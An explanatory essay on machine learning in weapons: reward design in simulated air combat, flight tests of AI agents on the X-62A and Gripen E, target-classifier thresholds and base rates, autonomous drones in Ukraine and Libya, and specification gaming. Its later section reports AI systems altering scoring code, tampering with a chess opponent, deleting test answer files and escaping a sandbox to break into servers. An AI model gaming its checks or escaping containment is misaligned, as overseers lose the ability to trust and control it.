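Chengwei Li, Junlin Liu and Yang Gao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences combine reinforcement learning with evolutionary search in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*. In their simulation, two aircraft fight two others beyond visual range in an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. Each aircraft carries four missiles, and a fight lasts at most fifteen minutes.

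The policy receives 19 numbers. Eight describe its own aircraft, six the nearest enemy and five the nearest incoming missile. It chooses among ten commands, such as turn, climb, dive and launch a missile, and a separate flight-control module carries out the manoeuvres. Unlike the AlphaDogfight agent, this policy learns when to fire.

At each step the reward is

r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × position + 0.3 × threat

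The result term is +1000 for a victory and −1000 for a defeat, and it counts only at the end of the fight. The position term lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the aircraft points straight at a nearby enemy. The threat term is 0 when no missile is coming and falls towards −1 as a missile approaches.

After weighting, a victory is worth 300 points, while the position term adds at most 0.4 per step. Before discounting, matching one victory would take 750 steps in a perfect position. The shaping terms are meant to guide the policy until it has learned to win.

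The formula also determines what the policy can ignore. A victory is worth the same whether one of the two aircraft is lost or neither is, and wasting a missile carries no direct penalty. No term concerns identification or bystanders. The simulator labels the other side's aircraft as enemies and includes no other traffic, so training in it can't teach a policy to hold its fire near an airliner. This simplification is reasonable for a study of tactics, but the win rate is no evidence about whether the policy would attack the right things.

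Other researchers have put part of this into the reward. Selmonaj and colleagues subtract 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft but 5 for leaving the area, while destroying an opponent earns between 1 and 2. They also wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but their formula as printed adds the share of ammunition already used, so a kill earns more after more shots. This may be only a misprint, but a training program would apply such a formula exactly as written.

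The evolutionary part of Li, Liu and Gao's method runs every 20 episodes:

1. The program makes five altered copies of the current policy by adding random changes to its parameters, together with a push towards less predictable actions.
2. Each copy, and the current policy, fights ten rounds against opponents from a pool. Its fitness is the team's average discounted reward.
3. If the best copy beats the current policy by more than 5 points, the program blends it in: θ ← (1 − τ)θ + τθ_best, where τ is a fraction that shrinks as training goes on.
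4. The program tests the current policy against a hand-written one, and adds it to the opponent pool if it wins more than half the time.

This method only partly resembles a genetic algorithm because it has no crossover between candidates. Reinforcement learning continues between these rounds and makes small, directed improvements, while the random copies may include a policy that small steps would miss. The blend in step 3 is a new policy. A neural network halfway between two good ones need not behave like either, and the ten test rounds covered only the two originals.

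During training, the program gradually shifts the mix of opponents towards stronger ones, measuring each opponent's strength by how often it beats the same hand-written policy. The win rate settled at about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 of the 2,500 episodes.

Li, Liu and Gao also trained a version against opponents of fixed difficulty, and it too won often. They warn that this high win rate came mainly from overfitting, meaning that the policy had adapted to a single strategy rather than improved at air combat in general. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the opponents were. The 0.9 figure comes from fights against the method's own training opponents.

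In a tournament, which was a better check, the hybrid fought each of several rival methods 1,000 times from random starting positions and had a clear advantage. But those rivals had trained in the same simulator against the same kind of opponents. The tournament is evidence that the hybrid learns better than the other methods under these conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how the policy would fight a human pilot or a real aircraft.

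### The X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. Software can fly the aircraft, and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme brought learned agents to it. AlphaDogfight was the programme's preliminary stage.

In the first flights, the agents faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons. In 2023 they flew close-range manoeuvres against a real F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in an AI-controlled F-16. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the F-16 manoeuvred at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

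These flights showed that software could fly hard combat manoeuvres on a real aircraft, but the conditions were still far from those of war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In many tests, the other aircraft existed only as a data file.

In eight flights in April 2026, an AI agent used real sensor data to fly the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 trainer jet, as reported in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). An infrared sensor pod tracked the T-38 by its heat and passed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. Such data is noisier and less complete than the perfect information of AlphaDogfight, so these flights tested how the agent handled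 imperfect data, which the earlier flights had not done.

Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* rightly describes the intercepts as practice. The T-38 had people on board, so the exercise can't have ended with a live shot at it, and the test's designers had chosen the target. The agent showed that it could steer towards a given target using live data. Lockheed Martin's announcement did not say whether the agent was trained with reinforcement learning, so the flights are stronger evidence about AI control in general than about that training method.

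A safety pilot is aboard every X-62A test flight and can take over, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In parallel tests that month, the Test Pilot School tried out improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such limits apply regardless of what the learned policy outputs.

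### Centaur and the Gripen E

The Gripen E, made by the Swedish company Saab, is a fighter that armed forces buy and use, whereas the X-62A is an experimental aircraft. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Gripen E made three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Helsing (2025) says that it trains Centaur by reinforcement learning with self-play, and that the agent flew complex manoeuvres over the Baltic Sea in a combat scenario beyond visual range.

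The pilot handed control of the aircraft to Centaur, which chose the manoeuvres and gave the pilot commands to fire. Any actual launch would have been up to the pilot, but a pilot with only seconds to assess such a command may still depend heavily on it. In AlphaDogfight, by contrast, the simulator applied damage automatically, and in Li, Liu and Gao's simulation the policy launches missiles itself.

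GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that the trials ended against a real Gripen D, which had a human pilot, so the shots at it can't have been live. According to Saab, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control. This was a more demanding test than repeating one set-up, but three flights can cover only a small part of the conditions a fighter might meet.

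Saab has since flown its own agents, and announced in November 2026 that they had controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes how these agents accumulate simulated flight hours and use the results to improve their decisions against defined objectives. That resembles reinforcement learning, though Saab says only that its agents use various AI methods.

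The Bulgarian news report *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция* (Таралеж) notes that Saab has not published the number, dates or individual results of these test flights. A Saab manager estimated that the agents could enter operational use within a few months or a few years, depending on the Swedish armed forces and their procurement agency.

The same manager, Peter Nilsson, said that one hour of simulated training could provide the equivalent of a billion hours of human flying. Whether or not that number is accurate, it measures only the amount of training. If the simulator models a missile or a radar wrongly, the agent will learn behaviour based on that error, and more training will reinforce it. This is one form of the simulation-to-reality gap.

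Helsing intends its Centaur agent to carry out missions autonomously on the planned CA-1 Europa, an aircraft with no pilot (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing*). In September 2026 Helsing demonstrated Centaur to a German minister in a simulator, where it beat two former military pilots several times. The company hopes to fly its uncrewed jet in 2027, according to the news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Rüstungsindustrie*.

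When Centaur flew the Gripen, the person who received its commands to fire sat in the cockpit and could take back control. If it flew an uncrewed jet, someone would have to do both over a data link, or the software would have to act without them. Reinforcement learning doesn't determine which, because designers can connect the same trained policy to a warning light, to a request for permission or directly to a weapon.

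### Language models

The policies in the published simulations take in numbers such as distances and angles, and output control movements or a choice from a short list of commands. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent did this fifty times a second. None of the agents above needs a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to fly.

Saab plans to use language models to support communication between its agents and their operators. UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*, which relays a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, says that Sferical AI, a Swedish computing venture that Saab co-founded, is meant to develop these models, along with models that combine language with images. Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* describes the same purpose.

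This is a documented plan for an interface, not evidence that a language model selects targets or fires weapons. One company's plan also does not show what other developers or armed forces are doing, some of which may be secret.

A language model used only as an interface between a pilot and an agent could still affect the use of force. If it mistranslated the pilot's spoken order into instructions, the agent could go after the wrong aircraft. It could also give an inaccurate summary of what the agent was about to do, and the pilot might approve an attack on that basis. Testing the flight policy alone would not reveal either error.

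## How does a learned classifier decide what counts as a target?

The air-combat agents never had to identify a target, because a simulator or test designers had already specified the opposing aircraft. A weapon that selects its own targets must assign a label such as "tank" or "truck" to raw sensor readings.

An engineer can write the rule for recognising some targets by hand. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition developed in the 1980s, can search an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar whose emissions it detects. James Vincent describes it in a Verge article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook. Vincent quotes Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, who points out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. An image classifier,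 however, might mistake the child for a soldier.

Kayser and Pletsch (2023) also write in *Increasing complexity* that the guns that shoot down incoming projectiles have simple target profiles, so an operator has a better chance of understanding what might trigger them. A tank is much harder to define by its image, because the pixels change with the light, the viewing angle and the mud on the hull. A hand-written rule that covered every combination would be impractically long, so developers train a classifier on examples instead.

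### From labelled images to a score

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that people have labelled. Developers commonly split the labelled data at random, then train the model on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The same method works on infrared images, radar echoes and sound.

Suppose a classifier has three labels: "tank", "truck" and "neither". For each image, the network calculates a raw score z for each label, and a standard formula turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

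p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become about 0.84 for "tank", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "neither". During training, the error for one image is usually −ln p, where p is the number given to the correct label. If the object is a tank, the error is 0.17. If it is a truck, the error is 2.17, and the program changes the parameters so that similar images score higher for "truck".

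The 0.84 is the confidence score. It can be read as an 84 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 84 per cent of the objects with this score are tanks. A classifier that is calibrated on its test data may not be calibrated in a place with a different mix of objects.

The formula also makes the numbers add up to 1 whatever is in the picture. If the only labels were "tank" and "truck", a combine harvester would have to score at least 0.5 for one of them. Adding a "neither" label helps, but developers can train it only on pictures they thought to collect.

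### Moving the threshold

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the confidence score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. For example, at a threshold of 0.80, a classifier might detect 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flag 2 per cent of other objects.

If the designers lower the threshold to 0.50, the classifier might detect 99 per cent of targets but also flag 10 per cent of other objects. If they raise it to 0.95, it might detect only 80 per cent of targets but flag just 0.2 per cent of other objects. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the designers need a better classifier or sensor to reduce both.

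The best threshold depends on how bad a missed target is compared with a false alarm, and that can't be determined from the training data. The crew of a ship under missile attack may accept many false alarms over open sea, but the same threshold would be reckless for a munition searching a road that civilians use.

### The same classifier in two places

If a drone using the 0.80 threshold passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, the classifier flags 95 of the targets. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are correct.

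Now suppose the drone flies over a place where 1 object in 10 is a target. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 targets and 180 of the 9,000 other objects, so about 84 per cent of its alarms are correct. Nothing about the classifier has changed. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where d is the share of targets detected, f is the share of other objects wrongly flagged, and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are targets. The table applies the formula to all three thresholds:

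| Threshold | Targets detected | Other objects flagged | Correct alarms, 1 target in 100 | Correct alarms, 1 target in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 99% | 10% | 9% | 52% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 2% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.2% | 80% | 98% |

This matters most for a munition that attacks the first object to pass the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, in the place with few targets, the munition would attack after about 34 objects on average, with a 68 per cent chance that the object it attacks is not a target. That chance cannot be worked out from the classifier's 95 per cent detection rate alone.

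The developers can measure d and f on a test range, but b depends on the place and the day. If the enemy hides or withdraws most of its vehicles, b falls and a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if every remaining vehicle looks as it did in training.

A drone's camera takes many pictures of each object, so designers could require several alarms in a row before an attack. Requiring three would reduce a false alarm rate of 2 per cent to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, only if errors in different pictures were independent. They usually aren't, because whatever made a farm vehicle look like a launcher in the first picture is probably still there in the second and third.

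### When the battlefield differs from the training data

The calculation so far has kept d and f fixed, but they change too. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, note that testing a model on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept back from training, assumes that these examples resemble what the model will meet in use. In practice they often don't, a problem known as distribution shift. Tan et al. also expect more failures in open environments. Their example is a cleaning robot, which meets a much greater variety of conditions in a park than in an apartment.

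A battlefield is far less orderly than a park. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, argues that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in war as they did in testing. They need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data from development, and war gets in the way of all four. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people can be sure that some will happen but can't anticipate which. In a later summary of UNIDIR's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common data problems:

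- Incomplete data, for instance when smoke hides half of a vehicle.
- Low-quality data, such as images from a dirty or shaking camera.
- Incorrect or false data, which an enemy may supply on purpose.
- A mismatch between the data from development and those met in use, as when developers trained a classifier on summer images and soldiers use it in snow.

Some mismatches grow as a war goes on. Colijn and Podar give the example of armies that change their uniforms, which makes it harder for an older model to recognise combatants. Crews also change how their vehicles look by adding nets, branches and improvised armour. A burnt-out tank can still look a lot like a working one. Retraining on recent images helps, but those images don't show changes the enemy made after they were taken.

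Civilian vehicles in military use are a harder case, because the correct label may depend on information that isn't in the image. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, recorded a shipment of more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drive vehicles to the forces of Khalifa Haftar. It listed them as intended for use as "technicals", light trucks that fighters fit with weapons. The panel wrote that it would not normally count a transfer of such vehicles as a violation, but that the size and destination of this one should have raised suspicions. An image of one pickup from a drone's camera doesn't include that context, and if the weapon isn't mounted yet, a sharper image won't distinguish the pickup from a farmer's.

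### Misleading cues and deliberate deception

A classifier can also give the right answer by relying on something irrelevant, such as the background. Suppose most of the training pictures of missile launchers come from one army exercise on sandy ground, while most of those of lorries come from paved roads. Nothing in the training program restricts the classifier to features of the vehicle. If sand predicts the label well, training may adjust the parameters so that sand raises the score for "launcher". Kayser and Pletsch describe machine learning as statistical pattern recognition and contrast its reliance on correlation with human reasoning about causes.

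The random split makes this fault hard to notice. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the sand predicts the right label there too, and the classifier gets a high score. The fault shows up only when somebody tests the classifier on lorries in a desert or launchers on a motorway.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that in October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that, he said, could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video of the demonstration, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The video does not show whether a misleading cue, a badly chosen threshold or something else caused the error.

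People can also cause errors on purpose. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys to fool human observers, but a classifier may fail on changes that a person would barely notice or wouldn't be fooled by. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In another, a recognition algorithm identified an apple as an iPod because it had a paper label with "iPod" written on it.

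The demonstration and the two experiments are evidence that such errors happen, but not of how often. A useful error rate for a weapon would require a test on a known number of objects, including civilian objects like those in the area of use, under stated weather and terrain. Without such a test, there are no reliable values of d and f to put into the formula.

### What the drones in Ukraine decide

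Armed forces in Ukraine use on-board recognition in large numbers of drones, mainly because of jamming. Russian jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators, often in the last moments before impact, so Ukrainian developers moved part of the operator's work onto the drone.

The most common arrangement seems to be that a person still picks the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider, in an interview relayed by Таралеж, that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target on the video, and the software follows it and can complete the attack if the link drops. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works this way.

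A target lock needs much less recognition than a search does. The software has to find the marked object again in each new picture, which it can do without a label such as "tank". It can still fail, for example by switching to a similar vehicle that passes nearby. But the base-rate problem mostly disappears, because the software isn't searching thousands of objects for a target.

The Hornet, made by former Google head Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, is a more difficult case. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the company one of the key players in the use of AI on the Ukrainian front. Zhluktenko says the Hornet has a target lock, which it uses when a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre interrupts its satellite link.

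Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a different account that experts gave to the BBC. Nick Brown of the defence analysis company Janes said Ukraine can launch hundreds of these munitions towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away, and AI then directs them onto the Russian military targets they find. He said the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

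Zhluktenko describes a person selecting the target and the software finishing the attack, whereas Brown describes a person selecting an area and the software selecting the target. Brown's version would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon system if nobody approves the software's choice before the strike. Both accounts could be true, because units may use the same drone differently on different missions. Zhluktenko's regiment uses such drones, while Brown was describing from outside what the system can do. Neither account shows how many strikes happen without a person choosing the target.

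Ukrainian experts whom UNN interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication* describe partly autonomous drones. One said that an operator can guide a drone to the target area and that, if contact is lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself. He thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, and warned that on a 200-kilometre flight without an operator, an error could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side. Another said that AI for selecting and recognising targets is visible practically every time Ukrainian units show long-range strikes on Russian logistics. But armed forces choose which strikes to show, and they have little reason to publish footage of drones hitting the wrong target.

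Error rates also matter most in those strikes on logistics. According to Teslova, recent attacks have hit supply vehicles on the routes between Russia and southern Ukraine, including Crimea. A supply lorry looks much more like a civilian vehicle than a tank does, and these roads presumably carry civilian traffic too. Thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment may help a classifier detect military lorries, but it also needs many examples of civilian lorries to keep false alarms low.

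In some attacks, the software may also trigger the warhead. Таралеж reports Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukrainian forces launched drones from lorries near Russian airbases and, by Ukraine's count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes with the help of AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases beforehand, and bombers parked on a military airfield are among the easiest targets in war for a classifier to recognise.

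### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from two paragraphs in the 548-page report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. They describe fighting after the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord launched an offensive in March 2020. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It gave the example of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said these systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

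The general press picked up the story in May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

The panel's wording leaves even more open, because the "or" in the first passage means that remotely piloted drones could have carried out any particular attack. The sentence about the data link describes how the weapons were programmed, and it would be partly true of a Ukrainian drone with a target lock, which also needs no link once an operator has marked the target. The panel also called this a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" does suggest that the munition searches for targets itself, but the phrase doesn't establish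 that a munition did so in any particular attack.

In a careful article in The Verge about how little the panel's report established, Vincent still read too much into one passage. He took it to say that Haftar's troops "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but the phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems that Haftar's side was using.

The manufacturer's statements don't settle the matter either. STM had a commercial reason to promote the Kargu-2, which it advertised as having onboard machine-learning algorithms for use against targets such as vehicles and people. After the UN report, the company had a political reason to play down the drone's capabilities, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that it denied the drone could strike autonomously.

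Experts read the same paragraphs differently. Kallenborn thought they "heavily" implied that machine learning had selected targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way in Libya. He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute a casualty to one weapon.

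McDonald's position fits the published evidence better. The panel identified a transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya, which it dated to 27 May 2020 and attributed to Turkey. But the weapon's presence doesn't show whether it attacked autonomously. As Kallenborn himself said, a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. To tell the difference, investigators would need the munition's software settings and a record of the operator's commands, and they would depend on the people who used or supplied the weapon to provide both. The panel complained that Turkey either did not answer its enquiries about arms transfers or left out the details.

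## Why does optimisation produce behaviour its designers did not expect?

Developers use a search or a training process because they don't know the best behaviour, so some surprise is intended. Papasimeon and Benke, of Australia's defence research agency, give an example in *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (2021). Engineers usually program simulated pilots based on what experts say they do, so the simulated pilots reflect how people fly existing aircraft. Uncrewed aircraft will probably operate differently, so the agency wants algorithms to find tactics that its experts may not have considered.

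Surprising behaviour is sometimes good, because it does what the designers wanted in a way they hadn't thought of. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The fault is then in the score or in the simulator that calculates it. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible score, if pursuing that goal scores just as well during training. Its behaviour looks right until conditions change and the learned and intended goals require different actions. A developer who sees only a high score can't tell which of these three things has happened.

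### An interceptor that hides

Suppose a simulated interceptor earns 1 point for hitting an enemy bomber and loses 2 points if it is destroyed. Each engagement ends one way or the other, with equal chance. The average value of engaging is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

An interceptor that hides behind a hill scores 0, so the best-scoring policy never engages.

The training program is working correctly. The score makes one interceptor worth two bombers, so at even odds, fighting loses more points on average than it gains. The designers did not score the damage a bomber does if nobody stops it, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down.

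If the chance of a hit is p, engaging is worth p − 2(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 2/3. Against weak opponents, the policy would attack readily and seem to work. The designers would see it hide only when they tested it against an opponent of roughly equal strength.

An obvious repair is to subtract 1 point if the interceptor finishes without firing:

| Behaviour | Original score | With the penalty for not firing |
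| --- | --- | --- |
| Engage | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hide | 0 | −1 |
| Fire one missile from far out of range, then hide | 0 | 0 |

Engaging now scores higher than hiding, but wasting a missile scores higher than either. Subtracting 0.2 points per missile fired wouldn't help, because wasting one would lose only 0.2 points, while engaging with one would lose an average of 0.7.

The designers could instead raise the reward for a hit to 3 points. Engaging at even odds is then worth 0.5 points on average, and the policy will attack whenever its chance of a hit is above 40 per cent. But if the simulator gives the same reward for every hit, a decoy that can't shoot back is worth a guaranteed 3 points, and the policy may chase decoys while the bombers fly past.

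Subtracting points when a bomber reaches its target comes closer to what the designers meant. But if the simulation stops after ten minutes, an interceptor could avoid the penalty by merely delaying the bomber until the simulation ends.

Published scoring systems for air combat involve similar choices. ALPHA's fitness function also subtracted points for danger, so the points for kills had to be large enough to make fighting worthwhile. Li, Liu and Gao's reward could instead encourage too much risk, since a victory earns the same reward whether or not one of the two aircraft is lost.

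Papasimeon and Benke describe three different scores for one manoeuvre, getting behind another aircraft and staying there. The loosest gives 1 point whenever the pursuer is within 90 degrees of the target's tail and has the target within 90 degrees of its own nose. It ignores distance, so a pursuer 50 kilometres behind scores the same as one in firing position. The strictest narrows the angles to 60 and 30 degrees, and also requires closely matched speeds and a distance within the weapon's range. This score would be much harder to exploit, but an untrained policy would hardly ever earn a point. The third score avoids this problem by combining angle and distance smoothly, much as reward shaping does.

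Designers therefore face a trade-off between a score that is easy to learn from and one that is hard to game. Papasimeon and Benke report that developing a workable score was "a primary challenge" in all evolutionary research with their simulator.

### Loopholes that searches have found

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprise, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers who work with evolutionary search. The contributors sent in their best stories, so the collection can't show how often a search goes wrong. But they say the most common surprise is probably that a search selects for something other than what they intended.

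In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. In his simulator, a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. The evolved controllers braked so hard that the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave them a perfect score on that measure.

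This example applies fairly well to weapons. Feldt's controller could only change the pressure on two drums, but even that narrow set of actions let it exploit an error in the simulator.

Other cases seem to require a system that can take a wider range of actions. A program called GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each version passes. In one experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. A flight policy could not do this if its only actions were to turn, climb, dive and launch missiles.

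A system that can only choose moves in a game might still crash an opponent's software. Students at the University of Texas held a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe competition on an unlimited board, and one of them entered an evolved neural network that could only name squares. It won many games by naming a square extremely far away. The other programs tried to expand their model of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited. If an air-combat simulator counted a crashed opponent program as a defeated aircraft, training could reward manoeuvres that cause the crash.

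Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he varied the inputs, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck.

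A developer who tests many candidate weapons, discards the failures and trains new ones from the survivors is also selecting for whatever passes the test. A weapon that developers train and test only once could not evolve this way.

Some of the strange results were improvements, which an engineer who rejected every odd-looking behaviour would have thrown away. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and some of them reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning was more robust than the textbook method of steering steadily towards the brighter side, although it looked less efficient. The spinning robots kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with hardware differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often.

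Telling a good surprise from a bad one usually requires knowledge of the subject. One evolutionary search produced a lens system that performed twice as well as two designs researchers had thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to forbid it. Lehman and colleagues advise developers to check regularly what their simulated solutions do, as well as how they score, and to search for loopholes as an adversary would.

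### Gaming by current AI systems

More recent cases come from AI systems built on large language models that can write and run code. METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in 2025 that the newest models sometimes altered the code that scored them, or found a stored answer and copied it. The same year, Palisade Research asked models to beat a stronger opponent at chess, and some tried to delete or modify the opponent's chess program.

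In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The 2025 findings show that specification gaming did not disappear as AI systems became more capable, but they would not carry over directly to an air-combat policy. The agents could read files, write programs and send messages over a network. A policy that receives 19 numbers and chooses among ten commands can't read or change its own scoring code, so it can only exploit loopholes it can reach by flying and firing.

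Language-model agents could affect a weapon during development. If developers asked one to write the simulator or the tests for a flight policy, it might produce tests that the policy passes too easily, though none of these cases showed that happening.

### When the wrong goal earns full marks

A system can score perfectly without learning the intended goal. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were which in each generation, so that a network would have to learn the difference during its own lifetime.

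Some networks did very well while ignoring almost everything about the objects. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and these networks had evolved to refuse an object if the last one was food and eat it if the last one was poison.

The score rewarded what the researchers wanted, which was eating food and refusing poison. But the fixed order alternated food and poison, so eating every other object earned the same points as eating only the food. Once the researchers noticed the pattern, they easily solved the problem by randomising the order, so that the alternating rule would be right only about half the time.

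The same thing could happen to an interceptor. Suppose that in its simulator every hostile aircraft flies low and fast, while every friendly one flies high. Attacking hostile aircraft and attacking anything low and fast then earn the same score, so training does not favour the intended goal. A policy that learned the second goal would attack a damaged friendly jet returning low and fast. Under this kind of distribution shift, the policy can do harm using only its ordinary command to fire. Restricting it to a narrow set of actions therefore protects less against a wrongly learned goal than against most kinds of specification gaming.

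There is much less direct evidence about weapons. Colijn and Podar use invented scenarios to apply these ideas to weapons. In one, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements follows aid convoys instead. In another, a system meant to reduce the sound of gunfire in an area attacks building sites and fireworks. The scenarios illustrate the concepts well enough, but Colijn and Podar also write that AI "resists shutdown", as if this were an established property of autonomous weapons. They support this claim with another invented scenario and a theoretical paper, not an experiment.

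### From the simulator to a 20-gram robot

Even a policy that has learned the right goal may fail outside its simulator. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in its training simulator and in the world. Every simulator contains errors, and a search tends to favour candidates that benefit from them. In one of Karl Sims' early experiments with evolved swimming creatures, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors built up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

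In *Behavior Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2016) measured the gap on a real flying robot, the DelFly Explorer, built at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The robot weighs 20 grams, flaps its wings and carries two tiny cameras. It had to find an open window in a square room and fly through it. The DelFly is an unarmed research robot, but the method resembles the one Masek and colleagues used to evolve behaviour trees.

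The researchers evolved a population of 100 trees over 150 generations. A simulated flight scored 1 if the robot went through the window, and otherwise

F = 1 / (1 + 3e)

where e is its final distance from the centre of the window in metres. A flight that ended one metre away thus scored 0.25. The best tree had 32 nodes, of which only 8 affected its behaviour. The robot drifted gently to the right by default, turned hard right near a wall, and turned moderately left when it detected the window.

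This tree succeeded 88 per cent of the time from 250 random starting positions in the simulator, compared with 82 per cent for a larger tree that the researchers had designed by hand.

On the real robot, both trees failed at first. The researchers listed the main differences:

| | Simulator | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tightest turn (radius) | 1.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Response time of the controls | 2.2 s | under 1 s |
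| Decisions per second | 10 | 12 |
| Left and right turns | symmetric | asymmetric |
| Air | still | draughts near the window |

The real room was also smaller, 5 metres across instead of 8. The window detector never reached the certainty that the evolved tree required, so the robot never turned left towards the window.

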